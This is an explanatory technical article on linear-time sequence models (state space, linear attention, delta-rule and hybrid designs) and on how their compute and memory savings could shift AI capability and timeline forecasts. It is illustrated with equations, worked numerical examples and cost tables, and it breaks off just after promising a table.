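# How a shift to linear-time sequence models would change AI capability forecasts

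## What are linear-time sequence models, and why would they matter to a forecast?

A linear-time sequence model is a neural network whose total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, or other ordered data, that it processes. It keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each new item. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are instead transformers, which compare each item of text with every earlier item. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long needs roughly four times as many.

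The main kinds of linear-time model are linear attention and state space models, of which Mamba is the best-known family. Hybrid models mix linear-time layers with transformer layers. Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese Qwen and Kimi teams have all trained hybrids. The Allen Institute's paper, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), says the field has no consensus yet on whether the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching.

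People who forecast AI progress mostly extend past trends, and much of the data behind those trends comes from transformers. A different architecture, or overall network design, could alter those trends by making the same progress cheaper or by changing what models can do.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. After "The nurse lent her keys to Omar, and that evening he gave them back to the", the most plausible next word is "nurse". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word and the comma count as one token, this unfinished sentence has 17. The text available to the model at a given moment is its context, which can be one sentence, a whole book, or the log of many hours' work by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor).

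The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them using the model's parameters. Parameters are adjustable numbers, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a computer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference means using the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The model produces one token at a time and adds each one to the context for the next. Developers pay for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it.

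Attention is the step that passes information between tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system that used only attention for this. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. At the last "the" in the example, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token so far to get one score per token. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If training has gone well, "nurse" gets a large weight, and information about it passes from the second token to the seventeenth in a single step, as it would if they were seventeen thousand tokens apart.

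This directness requires more computation per token as the text gets longer. The first token attends only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on, which makes 153 comparisons for the 17 tokens. A sentence of 34 tokens needs 595. Vaswani and colleagues knew of this growth but had good reason not to worry, because sentences in the translation systems of 2017 were usually shorter than the lists of numbers that represented each token. Under that condition, attention takes less computation than the recurrent networks it replaced. With more recent contexts of tens of thousands of tokens, it takes more.

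### Open pages and a notebook

Full attention, the operation just described, requires a model to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in what is called the KV cache, and reread them for each new token. As *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) explains, the memory and computation needed for each output token grow in proportion to the length of the input, so generating a text of n tokens takes computation on the order of n².

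A linear-time layer carries a state, a block of numbers of fixed size, from token to token. The state is the layer's only record of earlier tokens, and updating it takes as much work at the ten-thousandth token as at the tenth. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* defines a state space model by two equations. The first computes the new state by transforming the old one and adding a contribution from the current token. The second computes the layer's output from the state alone. Other linear-time designs differ mainly in how they update the state.

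A linear-time layer needs much less memory than a standard attention layer when the context is long. For a context of about 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues put the KV cache of one standard attention layer at 512 mebibytes (a mebibyte is slightly more than a million bytes). A common way to save memory is to have several queries share the same keys and values, which reduces the cache to 128 mebibytes. The state of one of their linear-time layers takes 1.05 mebibytes. Doubling the context doubles the size of either cache but doesn't change the size of the state.

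The notebook's weakness is that its owner has to choose what to write down before knowing what will matter later. This causes little trouble in the example sentence, but in a thousand-page record of who lent keys to whom, the notes will omit some lenders or confuse them with one another, while the reader with the open pages can still look each one up. According to Merrill and colleagues, the tasks that models with a bounded state struggle with are copying and recall, which require retrieving something exactly from earlier in the context.

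Fixed-size memory is older than the transformer. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a standard language model before 2017, also carried a state from token to token. Its update rule forced the computer to process a text one token at a time, which made training slow. Fixed-size memory has come back because the newer linear-time models have simpler update rules that let a computer process many positions of a training text at once.

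### What a scaling law predicts

Whether an architecture deserves attention from forecasters depends less on how it performs today than on how it improves as developers make it larger. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's errors fall along smooth curves as its size, its training data and its training computation grow. A formula fitted to such curves is a scaling law. The version in most common use, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, is

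L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token. Lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable.
- A and B are constants that set the size of the penalty for having too few parameters or too little data.
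- α and β are exponents that set how quickly each penalty shrinks as N or D grows.

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so a model of a given size that needs half the tokens needs about half the computation.

A new architecture can improve the constants or the exponents, and these affect a forecast very differently. Suppose that the exponent β is 0.22, close to the values that Merrill and colleagues fitted, and that a new design only lowers the constant B by 10%. It then reaches any given loss with about 1.6 times fewer tokens (1/0.9 raised to the power 1/0.22), whatever the model's size. If B instead stays the same and β rises from 0.22 to 0.23, the saving is about 2.5-fold against a transformer trained on a billion tokens and about 3.7-fold against one trained on ten trillion. On a graph with logarithmic axes,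 a better constant moves the line sideways, while a better exponent makes it steeper. A design with a good constant but a poor exponent can therefore outperform transformers in every small experiment and still do worse at the scale of the leading models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether past changes to model design improved the scaling exponent or only a constant factor. The team trained small LSTMs and small transformers and compared the computation each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which suggests a better exponent. They then reversed four improvements made since 2017 in a modern transformer. The modern version was better by a constant factor, but the exponents were nearly identical. Most of the individual changes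 they tested saved less than a factor of two.

Their largest models had under 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so the size of the LSTM's disadvantage at today's scale is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, commenting on an earlier version of the study, called this "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Fits to small models have misled researchers before. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) recounts that Kaplan and colleagues' exponents favoured very large models trained on relatively little text, and that Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion.

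Still, the LSTM result is some evidence against linear-time models, because the clearest known gain in exponent came when the field moved away from a fixed-size memory. Gundlach and colleagues tested a plain single-layer LSTM and none of its later variants, so they did not isolate the memory as the cause. A newer linear-time model may well keep the transformer's exponent, but researchers would have to measure it to know.

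### Three kinds of forecast

Compute forecasts predict how much calculation developers will use to train and run models, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Raw totals understate progress because better methods get more out of each operation, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer spends 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as some baseline, the effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, investment and hardware prices determine the physical FLOP available in a year, and algorithmic progress converts this into effective FLOP.

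An architecture that reduces training compute enters the forecast as a compute multiplier, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. Algorithms are already improving quickly. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better pre-training algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). A more recent estimate for all of training, including better data, is a factor of ten per year, with a range from 2 to 50. It is one writer's best guess, published in an Epoch AI newsletter that does not necessarily represent the organisation's views. A multiplier of two from architecture would equal about eight months of progress at the first rate and less than four at the second. The trend may already include some of that gain, since past progress includes changes of architecture.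 Reducing the compute needed for long contexts also affects the other half of the compute forecast, which is inference.

The second kind of forecast concerns the time horizon of AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains a regularly updated page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It defines the horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each agent several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's probability of success against the time people took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. METR reports that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. In May 2026 it added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

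METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A longer horizon therefore does not translate directly into a longer log for the model to read. METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so searching a ten-million-word text for scattered facts does not count as a long task. A linear-time model would gain nothing on this measure just from reading ten million words with less compute. It would gain if the longer context helped it with work such as debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault, and it would do worse if its state lost a detail from an early step that the agent needed later. Merrill and colleagues also report that some linear-time layers can follow a long series of changes to a variable. This could be a gain in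 ability, because transformers lack that skill in theory and the small transformers in their experiments failed to learn it reliably.

The third kind of forecast dates transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters often date narrower milestones on the way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to code. Their original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need, so errors in the other two kinds of forecast carried over into the date. They have since added two more ways to estimate this requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.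 Small changes in the inputs can shift the date substantially. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

A change of architecture could therefore move the forecast date either by making training cheaper, so that a given level of effective compute arrives sooner, or by bringing new abilities and weaknesses, which would change how much effective compute is needed. There may not be much time for either to happen. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that progress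 at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

### Pure and hybrid models

All of these effects depend on whether the new model is purely linear-time or a hybrid. *What Hybrid Models Mean for Scaling* gives the average computation per layer for a text of n tokens, each represented by d numbers. Full attention requires about n²d + nd², while a linear-time layer requires about nd². A hybrid with r linear-time layers for every layer of full attention requires nd² + n²d/(r + 1).

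At the common ratio of three linear-time layers to one attention layer, a hybrid model's quadratic compute term is a quarter the size of a transformer's, but doubling the text still quadruples it. A quarter of the layers also still keep a KV cache that grows with every token. A purely linear-time model's compute grows in proportion to length, so its advantage over a transformer widens without limit as contexts lengthen. A hybrid's advantage on the quadratic term cannot exceed a factor of four at this ratio. In return, its attention layers can still look up an exact detail from thousands of tokens earlier, which a fixed-size state may have lost.

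## How do state space, linear attention and hybrid models work?

The rule for updating a fixed-size state determines which details it keeps. Researchers developed today's rules through two approaches. One simplifies attention so that its memory doesn't grow with the input, and the other adapts equations that engineers use to describe physical systems. The approaches converged in 2024, when "Transformers are SSMs" showed that the state space layer in Mamba-2 was also a form of linear attention.

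### Removing the softmax

Write qₜ for the query at token t, and kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of each token i so far. Each is a vector, or list of numbers. The output of full attention is

oₜ = Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·qₜ) vᵢ / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·qₜ)

- kᵢ·qₜ is the token's score, the dot product of key and query: multiply the matching entries and add up the results.
- exp is the exponential function. It makes every score positive and widens the gap between high scores and low ones.
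- Both sums run over all tokens from 1 to t. The exponential and the division together make up the softmax.

Real layers also scale the scores by a constant and run several smaller copies of the operation, called heads, in parallel. The formulas in this section describe a single head.

The exponential acts on a key and a query together, so the layer cannot combine the old keys and values until it knows the query. It has to keep them all, which is why the KV cache exists. Linear attention, in its barest form, drops both the exponential and the division:

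oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·qₜ)

As Dborin (2026), in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, shows, the rest is rearrangement. The query now enters only by multiplication, so it can move outside the sum:

oₜ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here vᵢkᵢᵀ is a matrix, or table of numbers, with one row for each entry of the value and one column for each entry of the key. Each cell holds the product of the two entries. The sum of these tables is the state S. It no longer depends on the query, so the layer can build it up one token at a time and discard each key and value after use:

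Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses keys and values with 128 entries each, so the state of one head is a table of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, whatever the length of the text.

The original version of linear attention stayed closer to the softmax than many later designs do. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that it first passed keys and queries through a feature map, a function that turns a vector into another, possibly longer one. If the output is long enough, the dot product of the transformed vectors can approximate the exponential to any accuracy, but a longer output also makes the state larger. Later designs often leave out the feature map, and many also leave out the division, a step that can cause numerical instability.

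A small example shows a drawback of the simplification. Each key has two entries and each value has one, so the state is a row of two numbers, starting at (0, 0). The layer stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0), which makes the state (3, 0). Later it stores 5 under the same key, which makes the state (8, 0). The query (1, 0) now returns 8, which matches neither stored value. Full attention would return 4, the average, because identical keys get identical weights. In a real transformer, information about position can make the two keys differ, so the layer can favour the later one.

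Similar keys also cause errors. Suppose the state holds 3 under the key (1, 0), and the layer adds the value 10 under (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so the query (1, 0) returns 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 9 instead of 3. Full attention can avoid this error by using a longer query. With the query (20, 0), the scores are 20 and 12, the exponential turns that gap into a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, and the output is almost exactly 3. In linear attention, a longer query scales the correct value and the error by the same factor.

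Keys do not interfere with each other if their dot products are zero, but at most 128 keys can meet that condition when each is a vector with 128 entries. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, point out that some keys must therefore interfere once a text has more than 128 tokens. They also report that plain linear attention models language much worse than transformers do. Most work since has tried to use the limited space better.

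### Adding decay

The simplest remedy is to shrink the old state a little before each write:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The decay factor αₜ lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the example's second write gives 0.5 × 3 + 5 = 6.5 instead of 8. Small differences in α compound over a long text. A factor of 0.99 leaves 37% of a stored value after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000.

RetNet, an early design of this kind, uses a decay factor that does not depend on the text. Mamba-2 computes the factor from the current token, so the layer can hold its state through a passage and clear it when the subject changes. Gated linear attention also uses the current token, but computes a separate factor for each channel. A channel is one column of the state and corresponds to one entry of the key.

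Decay is poorly suited to correcting a single entry. To make the query (1, 0) return exactly 5, a layer with one decay factor has to set that factor to 0, which erases everything else it has stored. A separate factor for each channel helps in this example because the key occupies a single channel, but a trained model's keys generally spread over many channels.

### Writing only the correction

DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies a learning rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer first reads what the state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference:

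Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The write strength βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. Keys have length one. In the example, the state (3, 0) returns 3 for the key (1, 0). The new value is 5, so at βₜ = 1 the layer adds 2, the state becomes (5, 0), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. At βₜ = 0.5 the query would return 4, halfway between the old and new values. Values stored under keys at right angles to this one don't change.

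The same formula describes one step of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, on the squared error between the stored value and the new one. The state is in effect a small network inside the larger one, trained for one step on each token. Plain linear attention also takes a gradient step, but its objective has no target, so the update is just as large when the stored value is already right. Storing 3 twice under one key gives 6 with plain linear attention and 3 with the delta rule.

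The delta rule does not remove interference between similar keys. If the state holds 3 under the key (1, 0) and the layer writes 10 under (0.6, 0.8), the newer key returns exactly 10, but the older one now returns 7.92, which is still far from 3, though closer than the 9 that plain linear attention would return. DeltaNet also cannot clear its state quickly, because each token changes the state only along the direction of its own key.

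Gated DeltaNet, the design that Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh introduced, uses both tools. It shrinks the state first and then applies the delta rule to what remains:

S′ₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁

Sₜ = S′ₜ + βₜ(vₜ − S′ₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

Suppose the state is (3, 7), which stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under the key (0, 1), and the layer writes 5 under (1, 0) with α = 0.5 and β = 1. Decay first reduces the state to (1.5, 3.5). The correction is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and adding it to the first entry gives (5, 3.5). The layer has stored the new value exactly, but the unrelated value has halved. That value would have stayed at 7 with α = 1 and dropped to 0 with α = 0.

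Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh compared the three rules in models with 1.3 billion parameters that had to find a pass key hidden in a text. At about 8,000 tokens, Mamba-2, which only decays its state, succeeded 30.4% of the time, compared with 98.8% for DeltaNet and 91.8% for Gated DeltaNet. In a harder version, where the models had to find a number in about 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 18.6%, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. These results fit the idea that decay loses old facts and that a state without decay fills with clutter. But even Gated DeltaNet, which combines the rules, dropped to 29.6% on the harder version when the text doubled in length.

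### A separate decay for each channel

Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed for Kimi Linear, changes one thing in Gated DeltaNet. The decay factor becomes a list of factors, one per channel:

S′ₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ)

Sₜ = S′ₜ + βₜ(vₜ − S′ₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

Diag(αₜ) is a table with the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it scales each column of the state separately. If the state is (3, 7) and the factors are 0.1 and 1, the state decays to (0.3, 7). Gated DeltaNet would have to multiply both numbers by the same factor. Separate factors let a model use some channels for information it needs for only a few words and others for information it will need much later.

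Zhang and colleagues tested the change on small two-layer models with three artificial tasks: repeating a sequence backwards, looking up values by key, and keeping track of 64 stacks of items. Kimi Delta Attention had the highest accuracy on all three as the sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and it learned the reversal and lookup tasks much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2 failed all three. These tests isolate the update rule from the other parts of a language model, but results from models this small are weak evidence about large ones.

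More variants appeared in 2026. Gated DeltaNet-2 splits the write strength in two, so that one part controls how much old content the layer removes and the other controls how much new content it adds. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) separates the key used for erasing from the key used for writing. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) allows negative decay factors, so the state can rotate as well as shrink, and one layer can solve a wider range of problems.

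*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) puts several of these rules into one notation and shows that each newer rule reduces to the older one when its extra controls all take the same value. A newer design can therefore do everything its predecessor could, but it may be slower to train. In the paper's comparison of 350-million-parameter models, Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss, while Gated DeltaNet processed training text fastest. Those two runs also used different optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), so the gap in loss is not due to the update rule alone.

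### The state space route

State space models start from a description of change in continuous time, such as a control engineer might write for a motor or a circuit:

dh/dt = A h(t) + B x(t),  y(t) = C·h(t)

The input is x, the output is y, and h is the state. A determines how the state changes by itself, B how the input enters it, and C how the layer reads the output from it. Text arrives in separate tokens, so the model has to convert this into a rule for discrete steps. Mamba and Mamba-2 use

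hₜ = exp(ΔₜA) hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ

where Δₜ is the length of the step. If A is −1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and gives the new token little weight. A step of 2.3 keeps 10% and gives the token a great deal.

S4, the design by Gu, Goel and Ré that popularized this approach, uses the same A, B, C and Δ for every token, so the layer updates its state the same way for a comma as for a surname. Gu and Dao's Mamba, from 2023, computes B, C and Δ from the current token, so a trained model can use a large Δ for words worth storing and a small Δ for words it can ignore. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) credit this selectivity with raising Mamba to the quality of transformers.

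As the inputs to the update became more flexible, A became simpler. According to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), S4 used a structured matrix of complex numbers, Mamba a separate real number for each entry of the state, and Mamba-2 a single number for the whole state. With a single number, exp(ΔₜA) is a decay factor αₜ. If C is the query, B the key and x the value, Mamba-2's update is linear attention with decay, apart from a scaling factor and the layout of the table. Dao and Gu named this correspondence state space duality. It let Mamba-2 use the fast matrix multiplication that AI chips are built for.

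Mamba-3, published in March 2026, keeps the correspondence and makes three changes:

- The update takes in the previous token's input as well as the current one: hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + μₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ, with weights μₜ and γₜ that depend on the text. This approximates the continuous equation more accurately than Mamba-2's rule.
- The state uses complex numbers, which lets it rotate. Mamba-3 can consequently solve simple tracking problems on which Mamba-2 does no better than guessing.
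- Each step can write several inputs to the state and read several outputs from it. When Mamba generates text, the chip spends most of its time moving the state in and out of memory, and the additional arithmetic fills time in which its processors would otherwise stand idle.

Lahoti and colleagues found that, with these changes, a Mamba-3 model predicts text about as well as a Mamba-2 model with a state twice as large. By November, *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (2026) had re-examined the first change.

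### Why these layers train in parallel

During training the whole text already exists, so a transformer can process all positions together, in the large matrix multiplications that chips do best.

LSTMs could not compute their states in parallel, because at every token they passed the old state through a nonlinear function, which does more than scale its input and add to it. The computer could not combine many such steps into one, so it had to finish each state before starting on the next.

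Linear attention's updates are sums, so a computer can add the terms in any grouping. Yang, Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. L is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries in a key or value, and C is the chunk size.

| Method | Operations, roughly | Steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent: one token after another | Ld² | L |
| Parallel: every query against every earlier key | L²d + Ld² | a few |
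| Chunkwise: in parallel within chunks, in sequence between them | LCd + Ld² | L/C |

The chunkwise method, the usual choice for training, splits the text into chunks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens. Each token's output combines what its query retrieves from the state at the start of the chunk with what it retrieves by direct comparison with earlier tokens in the chunk. One matrix multiplication then adds the whole chunk to the state before the next chunk begins. The number of comparisons within a chunk grows with the square of the chunk's size, but that size is fixed, so the total number grows in proportion to the text's length. For 32,768 tokens, chunks of 128 reduce the number of sequential steps to 256. If d is also 128, the method takes roughly 130 times fewer operations than the fully parallel one.

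Decay adds little difficulty, because the computer only has to multiply each comparison of two tokens by the decay factors between them. Instead of the chunkwise method, the original Mamba used a parallel scan, which merges neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A scan has to write out the state for every token, which is slow unless the state is small. The chunkwise method avoids this by never writing out the states inside a chunk.

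The delta rule was harder to parallelise. Each correction depends on what the state held just before, and so on every earlier correction. Schlag and colleagues trained DeltaNet strictly in sequence, and the design attracted little interest until Yang, Wang and colleagues found a way round this in 2024. They noticed that the state is still a plain sum, Sₜ = Σᵢ uᵢkᵢᵀ, if uᵢ stands for the correction at token i in place of the full value. For a text that starts from an empty state, the corrections are

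uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Σᵢ uᵢ(kᵢ·kₜ)), summing over the tokens before t

In the worked example, u₁ is 3 and u₂ is 5 − 3 = 2, and their sum is 5. The formula uses the dot products between keys but not the state. Within a chunk, the formula gives a set of linear equations that the computer can solve with matrix operations. Yang, Wang and colleagues used the method to train a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet on 100 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention build on it.

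### How hybrids combine the two kinds of layer

Better update rules use the state more effectively, but its size stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues say they added full attention because retrieval from long contexts is the main bottleneck of purely linear models. Designers have tried several ways of adding full attention.

The most common hybrid design alternates whole layers of linear-time and full attention. Kimi Linear repeats a block of three linear-time layers, called Kimi Delta Attention, and one full attention layer. Jamba, an earlier hybrid, has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. Full attention does not inherently track word order, so transformers normally add position information to its keys and queries. Kimi Linear leaves this out because its linear-time layers already process the tokens in order and favour recent ones.

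Zhang and colleagues tested several ratios in models of one size with the same training compute. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would match the model's uncertainty, so lower is better. On text unlike the training data, perplexity was 5.77 with full attention only, 5.66 at one to one, 5.65 at three to one, 5.70 at seven to one, and 5.82 at fifteen to one. The differences among the three middle ratios are small enough that cost can decide between them. But perplexity is a weak guide to exact recall, which may need more attention layers than these figures suggest.

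In other hybrids, such as Hymba and Falcon-H1, some heads in a layer use attention while others run a state space model in parallel, and the layer combines their outputs. Bae and colleagues compared this design with alternating layers in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Both kinds of hybrid beat pure transformers and pure Mamba models, and parallel heads gave the best balance of quality and speed. The Kimi team still chose whole layers of each type because they found them simpler to engineer and more stable to train. Simplicity and stability matter more in a large training run than in a comparison of small models.

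Layers can also share memory. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), from Microsoft and Stanford, describes SambaY, a model in which a single full attention layer builds a KV cache. In the second half of the model, some layers read that cache, and others reuse the output of one state space layer. So the model stores one full cache, instead of one for every attention layer as an ordinary hybrid does.

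Some newer hybrids switch between attention and a linear-time operation partway through a text. TransMamba changes from attention to Mamba-2 once, at a position fixed in advance for each layer. *Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026) introduced Oryx, which can switch in either direction at any token. Oryx computes one set of keys and values and uses them to update a KV cache and a fixed-size state at the same time. Only the queries and a few small parts differ between the attention and linear modes, which share more than 90% of their parameters. In training, the researchers split each text into chunks of 128 tokens and randomly assigned each chunk to a mode, with three linear chunks for every attention chunk. When they instead trained on whole texts in a single mode, some models predicted much worse after switching to attention.

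Li and colleagues then had a 1.4-billion-parameter Oryx model read the first 97.5% of each text in linear mode and the rest in attention mode. On tests of finding facts in real documents, it averaged 43.9%, against 42.6% for a transformer and 30.4% for a pure Mamba-2 model. On tests of finding items planted in artificial texts, it scored 85.1%, against the transformer's 94.8%. Oryx had kept every key and value in its cache and could search them once it switched, so the results do not show that a fixed-size state can hold what these tests require. Linear mode saves the computation of reading the cache, but memory use still grows with the text. The texts were only about 2,000 tokens long, and the researchers, not the model, chose when to switch.

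### Why sparse attention is a different class

Sparse attention also reduces the computation needed to read a long text, but not the memory. The layer stores the key and value of every token, as full attention does, and each new token reads only some of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hybrid from November 2026, uses sparse attention in place of full attention in 24 of its 93 layers. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that a learned indexer in these layers picks up to 2,048 positions for each query. In a context of a million tokens, that is at most about 0.2% of the text.

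A linear-time layer cannot recover information it failed to store or has since overwritten, whereas a sparse layer that overlooks the right token at one step still has it in the cache, and the indexer can select it at the next. However, the sparse layer's cache grows with the text. Selecting tokens also takes work, and if the indexer scores every earlier token, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, even if each one takes little compute.

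Sliding window attention, which reads only the most recent tokens, is a linear-time design, though it may look like a form of sparse attention. A layer with a 2,048-token window can delete everything older, so its memory has a fixed size and its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh combined such layers with Gated DeltaNet layers in a hybrid model that is still linear-time throughout.

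## How much computation and memory does replacing attention save?

Replacing attention saves almost no computation on short texts but most of the computation on very long ones. A model also has to apply its parameters to every token, which takes the same amount of computation per token at any text length, so the saving depends on attention's share of the total.

A hypothetical transformer with 70 billion parameters illustrates the sizes involved. It has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that it represents each token by 8,192 numbers. It is dense, so every token uses every parameter.

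### Where attention overtakes the weights

Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the weights cost about 140 billion operations. In one attention layer, comparing a query with a single earlier token's key takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, and adding that token's value to the output takes the same again. For the token at position n, all 80 layers together need

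4 × 80 × 8,192 × n ≈ 2.6 million × n operations

Attention therefore takes as much computation as the weights for a token at about position 53,000, the crossover length. Before that point, most of the computation is in the weights, which a linear-time model also has.

The average token in a text is halfway through it, so attention adds an average of about 1.3 million operations per token for each token of the text's length. The table shows the average computation per token, with the computation for the weights set to 1.

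| Length of text | Full attention | 3-to-1 hybrid | Purely linear-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.94 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 1 million tokens | 10.4 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| 10 million tokens | 94.6 | 24.4 | 1.00 |

At a million tokens, the hybrid cuts computation about threefold and the purely linear-time model about tenfold. The last column leaves out the work of updating the state. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) puts this at roughly 7d² operations per head for each generated token, where d is the number of entries in a key. With 64 heads of 128 entries in each of 80 layers, the total is 0.6 billion operations, less than half a percent of the computation the weights require. Full attention requires more than this once the context exceeds 224 tokens.

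The top row matters most for training because developers do most pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, on fairly short sequences. Zhang and colleagues pretrained Kimi Linear on sequences of 4,096 tokens, a length at which attention would add only 4% to the example model's computation. Training also runs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters, but this multiplies both kinds of work by about the same factor. More efficient attention can therefore reduce the computation for ordinary pretraining by a few percent at most, and a larger compute multiplier would have to come from a model that learns more from each token.

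Full attention adds proportionally more computation when training sequences are longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on sequences of 64,000 tokens. At that length, full attention would add 60% to the example model's training computation.

Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which split most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. This makes the weights cheaper but leaves attention as it was, so the crossover moves to shorter texts. It falls at

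active parameters / (2 × number of layers × total width of the attention heads)

If the example model used only a tenth of its parameters per token, with the same attention, the crossover would drop from 53,000 tokens to 5,300. The bottom row of the table would then apply at one million tokens, where a hybrid would cut computation 3.9-fold and a purely linear-time model would cut it 95-fold.

Real mixtures of experts have different shapes, and the largest still use many parameters per token. *Kimi K3*, from the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, describes a Moonshot AI hybrid that has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. If all 93 of its layers used ordinary full attention with 96 heads of 128 entries, the crossover would come at about 45,000 tokens, close to that of the 70-billion-parameter model. For a dense model of the same size and shape, it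 would come at 1.2 million tokens.

### Memory

Suppose the example model's 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, each vector has 128 entries, and each entry takes two bytes. One layer then stores 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token, and 80 layers store about 0.33 megabytes. A million tokens need 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the weights occupy. A 3-to-1 hybrid keeps a cache in only 20 layers, which reduces this to 82 gigabytes. A purely linear-time version with 64 heads would store a state of 0.17 gigabytes however long the text is, as much as the transformer's cache for 512 tokens.

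Merrill and colleagues give sizes for single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 32,000 tokens. The right-hand column extends their figures to about a million tokens.

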